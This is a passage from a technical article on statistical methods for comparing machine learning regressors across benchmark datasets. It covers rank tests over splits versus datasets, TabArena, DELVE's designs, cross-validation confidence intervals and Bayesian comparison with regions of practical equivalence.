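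The effect on published conclusions is large. The average ranks that Ober and Rasmussen report for log likelihood run from 3.29 to 8.28. The critical difference is 1.05, so 28 of the 45 pairs of models differ significantly. Ranking the models by their mean log likelihood on each dataset instead gives nine observations and a critical difference of 4.52, and only six pairs then differ significantly. The printed means contain ties from rounding, so the exact number could change slightly. All six pairs set a plain network against a neural linear model that integrates out the noise level. The dataset-level analysis therefore still supports the conclusion that these models predict better than plain networks, but it finds no significant differences among the eight neural linear models, where the split-level analysis finds 12.

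Bui and colleagues' results also hold up in part. They report average ranks over the ten datasets too, and the best deep Gaussian process has an average rank of 2.30 among 16 methods. The critical difference for this comparison is about 7.3. Four of the eight neural network methods, including PBP and dropout, trail the best deep Gaussian process by more than that, but the best of the eight, with an average rank of 7.50, trails it by only 5.20. If each of the 166 splits counted as an observation, the critical difference would be about 1.8.

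Pooling splits also weights each dataset by its number of splits. In Bui and colleagues' diagram, the yacht data (308 rows) count 20 times as much as the song data (515,345 rows), which have only one split, even though the result on the song data should be more reliable.

The same problem affects the Wilcoxon test. Ober and Rasmussen used it over all splits to compare each tuned model with its untuned version, and found that tuning significantly improved the RMSE of seven of the ten models. The test treats the splits as independent and ranks differences in RMSE across datasets with different units, so concrete and Boston housing influence the result far more than naval propulsion or Kin8nm.

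Like the plain t-test on one dataset, the split-level tests support a narrower claim about the nine files alone. But readers usually take a ranking over nine different engineering and scientific problems as evidence about other problems too.

### Low power and a convenience sample

With so few datasets, a sound test often misses real differences. In the worked example, the jointly trained model has a higher log likelihood than the one with the regression added afterwards on eight of nine datasets and ties with it on the ninth, yet the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between them. Demšar had the same problem with 14 datasets and four versions of C4.5. The Friedman test was significant, but the best and worst average ranks differed by 1.18, less than the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.25. From the two tests, he could conclude only that some versions differed.

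The choice of comparisons also affects power. A paper that proposes one method needs to compare it only with each of the others, which for four methods means three comparisons instead of six. This reduction allowed Holm's procedure to find two significant differences in the C4.5 data. For studies that do need every pair, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) presents more powerful procedures than the Nemenyi test, but their power is still limited with only nine datasets. Even with ten datasets, a sign test needs nine wins, so if A is truly better on 80% of tasks, the test detects this only 38% of the time.

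Ranks also discard the size of each difference. Ober and Rasmussen point out that their rankings of untuned models do not reflect how badly some neural linear models fail on particular datasets. A method that comes last narrowly gets the same rank as one that comes last by 190 units of log likelihood. The gap between two methods' average ranks can also depend on the other methods in the table. Adding several variants that fall between methods A and B on most datasets widens the gap between their average ranks, even though their predictions haven't changed. Bui and colleagues' table includes six variants of the deep Gaussian process.

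A harder problem is that the UCI datasets are not a random sample of tasks. Williams describes the tasks in such a comparison as random draws from a distribution over tasks, and the conclusion as a statement about that distribution. But researchers donated the UCI datasets for their own reasons, Hernández-Lobato and Adams chose ten, and later papers used the same ten so that their results would be comparable. It is hard to say what population of problems includes yacht hulls, red wine and the release years of songs in these proportions. A researcher who develops a method while watching its scores on these datasets also, in effect, selects a method that suits them.

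Demšar simulated a related bias. He drew sets of ten from 40 datasets, with a higher chance of picking those on which one algorithm did well, and varied the strength of this preference to control how large the differences between the algorithms appeared. As he says, this would be cheating in a real evaluation. A significance test on the selected datasets cannot correct for the selection, so its p-value applies to the tasks that the selection favours.

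### Eight wins out of eight

A consistent difference in one direction across datasets is evidence that one method is better, and tests on single datasets miss this evidence. Goulet Coulombe relies on it for his modified network, which was ahead of the FT-Transformer on all eight datasets, although separate corrected t-tests showed no significant difference on any of them. If the two networks were equally good and the datasets independent, the probability that either network would win all eight is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008.

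These results are compatible. Each t-test checks whether one margin is large compared with the noise on that dataset, which is considerable with five splits. The sign test checks whether the eight margins have the same sign more often than expected by chance. Noise makes each sign less reliable, but if the methods are equally good it favours neither of them, so the sign test remains valid however noisy the individual scores are.

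The result is fragile, though. Seven wins out of eight give a two-sided p-value of 0.07. (Demšar's table of critical values lists seven out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level, but its values match a one-sided test, although the caption says two-sided.) Three of the eight differences were no larger than the change in scores between reruns, so one of them could easily have had the opposite sign. Without the limit of 5,000 cases on the larger datasets, the new network was ahead on six of eight, which gives p = 0.29.

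Eight wins also give only a rough estimate of the share of similar tasks on which the new network would do better, with a 95% interval from 63% to 100%. They don't show how large its advantage would be. The network might have won on every dataset because it was tuned more or trained longer, even if the method is no better.

Reporting the mean difference on each dataset alongside the sign test lets readers judge how consistent the differences are and how large. Bayesian hierarchical models can combine both kinds of information by jointly estimating the variation within and between datasets.

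### Benchmarks with more datasets

Some recent benchmarks for tabular data have addressed the shortage of datasets. *TabArena* examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Among other things, it required each dataset to come from a real prediction task suited to random splitting and to have at least 500 cases for training. The size requirement alone excludes the yacht and Boston housing data. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met the criteria.

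TabArena uses repeated splits for the purpose Demšar gives them, to make each score reliable. It runs ten repetitions of three-fold cross-validation (30 splits) on datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases, and three repetitions (nine splits) on larger ones. Small datasets get more splits because their scores depend more on chance. For most methods, the benchmark evaluates the default configuration and 200 random ones, and chooses among them by eight-fold cross-validation within the training data. This gives methods a similar number of trials, but the first version of the benchmark required training about 25 million models.

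TabArena combines results across datasets using Elo ratings, which are calculated from each method's wins and losses against the others. A gap of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 points to an expected win rate of 64%. Like ranks, Elo ratings avoid the problem of different units but ignore the size of each win.

The benchmark computes 95% confidence intervals for the ratings from 100 bootstrap rounds. What such an interval measures depends on the unit of resampling. Resampling whole datasets, with all their splits, shows how much a rating would change with other tasks. Resampling individual splits as if they were independent would produce the same false precision as a Friedman test over splits.

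The next table shows how the critical difference for ten methods depends on the number of observations.

| What counts as an observation | Number | Critical difference in average rank |
|---|---|---|
| UCI datasets without the song data | 9 | 4.52 |
| TabArena's regression tasks | 13 | 3.76 |
| All TabArena tasks | 51 | 1.90 |
| Splits of the nine UCI datasets | 165 | 1.05 |

With 51 tasks, the Nemenyi test can detect differences less than half as large as with nine. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses TabArena's task types separately and counts only 13 regression tasks, alongside 30 binary and eight multiclass classification tasks. A claim about regression methods alone would therefore rest on only four more datasets than Ober and Rasmussen used, although TabArena's team chose its datasets far more carefully.

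## Other designs, intervals and Bayesian comparison

A researcher with many datasets can avoid the problem of reused cases by treating each dataset as a single observation. If there is only one large dataset, the researcher can divide it into parts that share no cases. Results from separate training and test sets are independent, so the plain t-test becomes a fair test of expected risk. Most UCI datasets are too small to divide this way, so statisticians have also worked on confidence intervals for overlapping splits and on Bayesian methods that give probabilities instead of a p-value.

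### Disjoint training sets

*The DELVE Manual* (Rasmussen, Neal and colleagues, 1996) describes DELVE (Data for Evaluating Learning in Valid Experiments), a University of Toronto collection of datasets, software and stored results, built so that researchers could compare a new method with older ones under the same conditions. Rasmussen (1996) works out the statistics behind it in *Evaluation of Gaussian Processes and other Methods for Non-Linear Regression*.

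The simpler of DELVE's two designs uses I training sets, each with its own J test cases, and no case appears twice. Let d_ij be the loss of method A minus the loss of method B on test case j after both have trained on set i. The model is an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the differences among its sources:

d_ij = μ + a_i + ε_ij.

Here μ is the difference in expected risk, a_i is the effect of training set i (including any random initial weights), and ε_ij is the rest. Both a_i and ε_ij are normal with mean zero, and their variances are σ_a² and σ_ε². The model treats a_i as a random effect, so the conclusion extends to new training sets. The average of all the differences has variance

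σ_a²/I + σ_ε²/(IJ).

To test whether μ is zero, the researcher averages the differences within each test set and applies the plain t-test to the I averages, with I−1 degrees of freedom.

Rasmussen's example compares a nearest neighbour method with linear regression at predicting the ages of invented people, using four training sets and four test sets of 256 cases each. The nearest neighbour method's mean squared error was 39.9 lower (standard error 11.5, t = −3.5, p = 0.040). Of the squared standard error of 131, 59 came from differences between training sets and 72 from test cases. Unlimited test cases would therefore have lowered the standard error only to 7.7, whereas extra training sets would have reduced both parts.

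This comparison used 2,048 cases. The same design on the Boston data would put 63 cases in each training set and 63 in each test set, whereas a 90/10 split gives 455 and 51.

DELVE's other design saves data by testing every trained predictor on one common test set. Results then depend on each other through the test cases as well, so the model has a further random effect b_j, with variance σ_b², for test case j:

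d_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + ε_ij.

The variance of the average becomes σ_a²/I + σ_b²/J + σ_ε²/(IJ). No exact t-test exists for this model, and DELVE uses an approximate one, the quasi-F test. Let MS_a be J times the variance of the I training-set averages, MS_b be I times the variance of the J test-case averages, and MS_ε be the variance left after removing both effects. The statistic is

F = (IJ·d̄² + MS_ε) / (MS_a + MS_b).

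If μ is zero, the numerator and the denominator have the same expected value, so a large F is evidence of a difference. Rasmussen simulated the test with two equally good methods. When the training-set effect was large, the test gave far too many tiny p-values with two training sets, but the problem almost disappeared with four. DELVE therefore reports any p-value below 0.05 as "p < 0.05" when it is based on fewer than four training sets.

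The Boston data would provide four training sets of 100 cases and a common test set of 106. The result would be valid for methods trained on 100 cases, but it might not hold with 455 if the learning curves cross. Protein is large enough for four training sets of 10,000 and a test set of 5,730.

Rasmussen considered using cross-validation to make fuller use of small datasets but rejected it because the effect of overlapping training sets seemed too difficult to model. He concluded that datasets of a few hundred cases are unsuitable for benchmarking. He also described a weakness that remains even with disjoint sets. If one difference grows without limit, t approaches 1 however consistent the others are, so a single enormous error by the losing method can make the result non-significant. Rasmussen opposed deleting such outliers and argued that researchers who do not care about huge errors should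 choose a loss function that reflects this.

The Toronto group generated some datasets from realistic simulators because large real ones were hard to find. Kin8nm, the robot arm data in the standard UCI table, comes from DELVE. The DELVE website lists Boston housing among the datasets for developing and tuning a method. The website's advice, which later papers ignored, is that researchers who use a dataset this way should report performance on others.

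### Intervals for the error of one method

Researchers with too little data for disjoint sets can still try to compute a confidence interval for an average over overlapping ones. An interval's coverage is the share of datasets for which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Most work on such intervals concerns the error of one method. The formulas also apply to the case-by-case differences between two methods, but an interval with good coverage for one method's error may have worse coverage for differences.

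Bayle and colleagues published the simplest interval in 2020. It takes the n losses from one cross-validation, each from a predictor that did not train on that case, and treats them as independent. The interval is the mean loss plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the losses. Assuming independence is a mistake in the plain t-test, but this interval has a narrower target. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues explain that the target is the average true error of the predictors that the cross-validation actually trained. Bayle and colleagues proved that coverage of this target approaches 95% as the dataset grows, provided the algorithm is stable enough. The interval does not account for the better or worse predictors that other training sets might have produced.

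Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani aimed at the risk of the one predictor trained on the whole dataset. Their method, nested cross-validation, measures how far an ordinary cross-validation estimate tends to miss:

1. Set one fold aside and run a cross-validation on the remaining data. Call the estimated error e_in.
2. Train on all the remaining data and compute the average loss on the fold set aside, e_out.
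3. Square the difference between e_in and e_out, and subtract the estimated variance of e_out.
4. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The fold set aside gives an unbiased but noisy measurement, e_out, of a predictor's true error. The squared difference between e_in and e_out reflects both how far e_in is from the true error and the noise in e_out, and subtracting the squared standard error of e_out removes the noise. If e_in is 9.0 and e_out is 10.2 with a standard error of 0.9, the result is 1.44 − 0.81 = 0.63. A single result can be negative, so the method needs many repetitions. The square root of the average result, slightly adjusted for dataset size, is used as the standard error of the overall error estimate. The method also corrects that estimate for training on less than the full dataset. Nobody has proved that the interval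 has the right coverage.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 problems, nine of them regression. For most combinations of problem, algorithm and sample size (100 to 10,000 cases), they generated 500 datasets, computed the intervals and measured the true errors on 100,000 further cases. The first round covered linear models, ridge regression, decision trees and random forests, and took more than 135 years of processor time. Five kinds did well enough for closer study, none of them based on the bootstrap. The table describes these five and the interval from Dietterich's 5×2 design.

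| Interval | Training runs | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected t, 90/10 splits | 25 | Close to 95% for nearly all algorithms and sample sizes |
| Nadeau and Bengio's method of splitting within two halves of the data | 105 | Slightly more accurate than the corrected t, but with wider intervals |
| Nested cross-validation, five folds | 75 with 3 repetitions, 625 with 25 | Accurate on small datasets; worse for tuned neural networks with 3 repetitions |
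| Bayle and colleagues | 5 or 10 | Generally good but somewhat low; poor for decision trees, especially with many folds |
| One 90/10 split | 1 | About 4 points too low on average, with wide intervals |
| 5×2 cross-validation | 10 | About 90% for random forests on small datasets, and much lower on large ones |

The design in the last row trains on half of the data. A random forest keeps improving with more cases, so its error after training on half the dataset stays higher than after training on all of it. Larger samples narrow the interval around the wrong value. Corrected t intervals from 80/20 and 70/30 splits were less accurate than those from 90/10 splits for the same reason.

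For datasets of up to about 100 cases, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with at least 25 repetitions, or the method that uses two halves of the data. For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected t interval with at least 25 splits, each with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. Nadeau and Bengio saw little gain in power beyond 15 splits, but going from 15 to 25 still shortens the interval by about a tenth.

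These results support the corrected standard error in a much wider range of problems than Nadeau and Bengio's own simulations did, but with an important exception for regression. Every interval did very badly for squared error on three datasets with extreme outliers, heavy-tailed targets or strongly correlated inputs. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left these datasets out of their main results. One was a simulated version of the protein data from the UCI table. Capping the largest errors improved the coverage considerably, but the interval is then for the capped error.

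### A limit theorem for averages over splits

The proof for Bayle and colleagues' interval covers a single cross-validation. Fava proved a central limit theorem for averages over any number of random splits or repeated cross-validations. As the dataset grows, the average test loss becomes normally distributed around its target, which is again the average true error of the predictors actually trained. The main conditions are:

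- The cases are independent draws from one source.
- The losses have slightly more than a finite variance, which rules out the heaviest tails.
- The share of cases in each test set stays fixed as the dataset grows.
- The trained predictor approaches some limit as the training set grows.

The last condition does not require the limit to be the best possible predictor, and it allows convergence to be arbitrarily slow. Earlier theorems needed assumptions about how quickly an algorithm becomes stable, which are hard to verify for neural networks or random forests.

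Let v be the variance of the loss between cases, n the size of the dataset and π the share of cases in each test set. With K random splits, the variance in the theorem is

(v/n) × (1/π + K − 1)/K.

For a 90/10 split, π is 0.1. The second factor is 10 for one split, 1.45 for 20 splits and 1.09 for 100, and it approaches 1 as K grows. A single cross-validation has a factor of 1 because it tests every case exactly once.

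Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, which ignores the effect of the training cases, gives the same factors. The approximation becomes exact in Fava's limit, because all large training sets lead to nearly the same predictor. A dataset of 308 cases may be far from that limit, and Fava warns that the approximation can be poor when the test sets are small relative to the sample.

The argument has a gap when two methods are compared. If two networks would both learn the true relation from enough data, their predictions grow more alike as the training set grows, so the difference in loss on each case shrinks towards zero, and so does v. Most of what remains is the effect of the particular training sets, which is assumed negligible in the theorem. A normal interval can therefore be too narrow when two methods perform almost equally, as many do in UCI tables.

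Fava's solution is a different test, which compares a method with a simple baseline such as always predicting the mean. For each split, it subtracts the baseline's error on the whole dataset from the method's error on the test cases. The two errors are averages over different sets of cases, so their difference contains some sampling noise even if the predictors are identical. The test divides each difference by its standard error, keeps only those that favour the method, squares them and adds them up. It then compares the sum with sums simulated from normal variables that have the same correlations as the splits. A significant result means that at least one of the trained predictors beats the baseline. An appendix extends the test to two algorithms trained on the same splits. Even then, the result applies to the predictors trained on this dataset, not to expected risk.

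### From a p-value to three probabilities

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A is better than B, or that the difference is too small to matter, which none of these intervals or tests does. It needs a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before the data arrive, and uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution. Rasmussen tried this on the nearest neighbour example and found a probability of 2.3% that linear regression was the better method, close to half the p-value of 0.040. Williams recommends Bayesian comparison in general, citing the well-known problems of significance tests. For overlapping splits he points to the correlated t-test of Benavoli and colleagues, whose tutorial *Time for a change* also discusses Nadeau and Bengio's correction.

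The correlated t-test assumes that the K paired differences are normal with mean μ and a common variance, and that any two of them have correlation n_te/(n_te + n_tr), as in Nadeau and Bengio's approximation. Under the usual flat prior, all values of μ are equally plausible, and so are all orders of magnitude of the standard deviation. The posterior for μ is a Student's t distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom, centred on d̄, with the standard error from the corrected t-test as its scale. If d̄ favours A, the posterior probability that μ favours B is half the two-sided p-value of that test.

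To judge whether a difference matters, the researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence from −r to r. The posterior then gives three probabilities: that A is better by more than r, that the methods are practically equivalent, and that B is better by more than r. For classifiers, the tutorial sets r to one percentage point of accuracy.

For example, the two neural linear models on Boston housing have RMSEs of 2.91 (A) and 3.05 (B), so d̄ = −0.14. If we again assume 20 splits at 90/10 and a correlation of 0.95 between the two models' errors, s_d is about 0.345.

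1. The scale is 0.345 × √(1/20 + 1/9) = 0.139.
2. Choose r = 0.10, which corresponds to 100 dollars in the price of a house.
3. The lower edge of the region, −0.10, lies 0.29 scale units above the centre of the posterior. The t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom has 61% of its probability below that point.
4. The upper edge, 0.10, lies 1.73 units above the centre, and 5% of the probability is beyond it.

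The probability is therefore 0.61 that A is better by more than 100 dollars, 0.34 that the models are equivalent, and 0.05 that B is better by more than 100 dollars. A researcher who requires a probability of 0.95 would not reach a verdict. The corrected t-test on the same numbers gives p = 0.33, which does not show whether the models are close or the data are weak. Here the data are weak, since the probability of equivalence is also far below 0.95.

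A Bayesian analysis does not by itself remove the problem of reused cases. If the researcher set the correlation between splits to zero, the probability that A is better by any amount would rise from 0.84 to 0.96, enough to declare a winner. The researcher cannot use the splits to correct this choice, because the correlation cannot be estimated from them.

The region has a large effect on the answer, as other widths show.

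| Region of practical equivalence | A better | Equivalent | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | less than 0.01 |

An author who picks the region after seeing the results can choose one that favours the answer that suits the paper. With r = 0.38, the probability of equivalence reaches 0.95, but a region that wide would also make nine of the ten models in that comparison look interchangeable, since their means lie within 0.34 of one another. Unlike percentage points of accuracy, RMSE doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. A margin of 0.10 is modest for Boston, but it is a quarter of the best model's error on energy and more than ten times the error on the naval data. The margin has to be based on how the predictions will be used, and benchmark predictions rarely have a practical use.

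The flat prior is also questionable because it treats an advantage of 100 as just as plausible as one of 0.1. Someone who knows how close such networks usually are might expect the difference to lie around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. Combining this prior with the Boston result, and treating the t distribution as normal for simplicity, moves the centre of the posterior from −0.14 to −0.08. With 20 splits of 506 cases, this reasonable change in the prior is enough to make equivalence the most probable answer, at 0.55, while the probability that A is better by more than 0.10 falls to 0.40.

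Rasmussen faced a harder version of this problem in the DELVE model, where standard flat priors for the two variances do not produce a usable posterior because they put unlimited probability near a training-set effect of zero. His replacement depends on the number of test cases, which the experimenter chooses arbitrarily. He left the Bayesian analysis out of DELVE, partly for this reason and partly because many researchers were sceptical of it.

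### Rankings that change with the training size

Zhan and colleagues, who trained six methods on 50 random subsets of each dataset at every training size, compared the scores with a Bayesian model. Besides the four UCI datasets, they used a simulated one. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, evaluates the whole predicted distribution and is better when lower. They model the score of method m on subset i as

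μ_m + γ_i + noise with standard deviation σ_m,

where μ_m is the method's average score and γ_i is the effect of a subset that is easy or hard for every method. The shared term γ_i does the work of pairing. Giving each method its own σ_m allows some methods to be more erratic than others.

The next table gives the posterior probability that dropout has a better average score than an ensemble of networks. A dash means the dataset was too small for that training size.

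| Training cases | Yacht | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | – | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the energy dataset, dropout is almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 training cases and almost certainly worse with 200. Its mean score improves from 0.139 to 0.095, while the ensemble's improves from 0.164 to 0.090. Crossing learning curves would produce this reversal, and more subsets of either size would not remove it. The order of methods also changes between datasets. Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for every weight in the network, beats dropout on concrete with 100 or more training cases but loses to it on the simulated data.

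More training data can make a ranking less clear. On Kin8nm, the probability that the ensemble beats a single plain network falls from 1.00 with 50 training cases to 0.74 with 500. Both methods' scores vary three to four times as much between subsets at the larger size, so the gap is harder to detect.

A probability of 1.00 also does not mean that one new experiment would show the same winner. Zhan and colleagues' minimum detectable difference between methods A and B is

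0.84 × √( Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B² ),

where the first variance is the uncertainty that remains about the two averages after 50 subsets, and 0.84 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls 80% of the time. (An appendix to the paper gives this constant as 1.28, which belongs to 90%, but the published results agree with 0.84.) On the simulated data with 50 training cases, dropout leads by 0.015, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.021. Averaging over 50 subsets makes dropout's lead look certain, yet a new experiment with one subset would favour dropout only 72% of the time.

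These probabilities describe the average over subsets of one training pool, scored on one test set. They probably overstate the certainty about new data from the same source, because the model treats the 50 subsets as independent. Zhan and colleagues write that separate random seeds prevent overlap between subsets, but different seeds only make identical draws unlikely. Fifty subsets of 100 cases must overlap when they come from a pool of 215. The expected overlap can be calculated from the pool sizes.

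| Dataset | Training pool | Fixed test set | Largest subset | Cases that two such subsets share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 215 | 93 | 100 | 47% |
| Energy | 538 | 230 | 200 | 37% |
| Concrete | 721 | 309 | 500 | 69% |
| Simulated | 840 | 360 | 500 | 60% |
| Kin8nm | 5,734 | 2,458 | 500 | 9% |

The fixed test set adds to the problem, because any luck in the choice of the 93 yacht test cases is the same in all 50 runs.

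The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the differences from two subsets, which cannot be determined from the published results. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance of the average difference is 1 + 50 × 0.1/0.9, or about 6.6, times its value under the model. The probability of 0.02 on energy with 200 cases would then become roughly 0.2, and the reversal there would no longer be well established. The probability of 1.00 on the simulated data with 50 cases would fall to about 0.95. On Kin8nm with 100 cases, the probability would stay above 0.99, because dropout's lead is nearly seven times the model's standard error. Two subsets of that size also share less than 2% of their cases, so the true correlation may well be lower than 0.1.

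DELVE's second design offers a partial fix, which is to record a score for each test case instead of one average per run. The model could then include a random effect for the test case and measure how much a different test set might change the result. The overlap between training sets is harder to remove because the yacht pool has room for only two disjoint sets of 100 cases, although the Kin8nm pool is large enough for 50.
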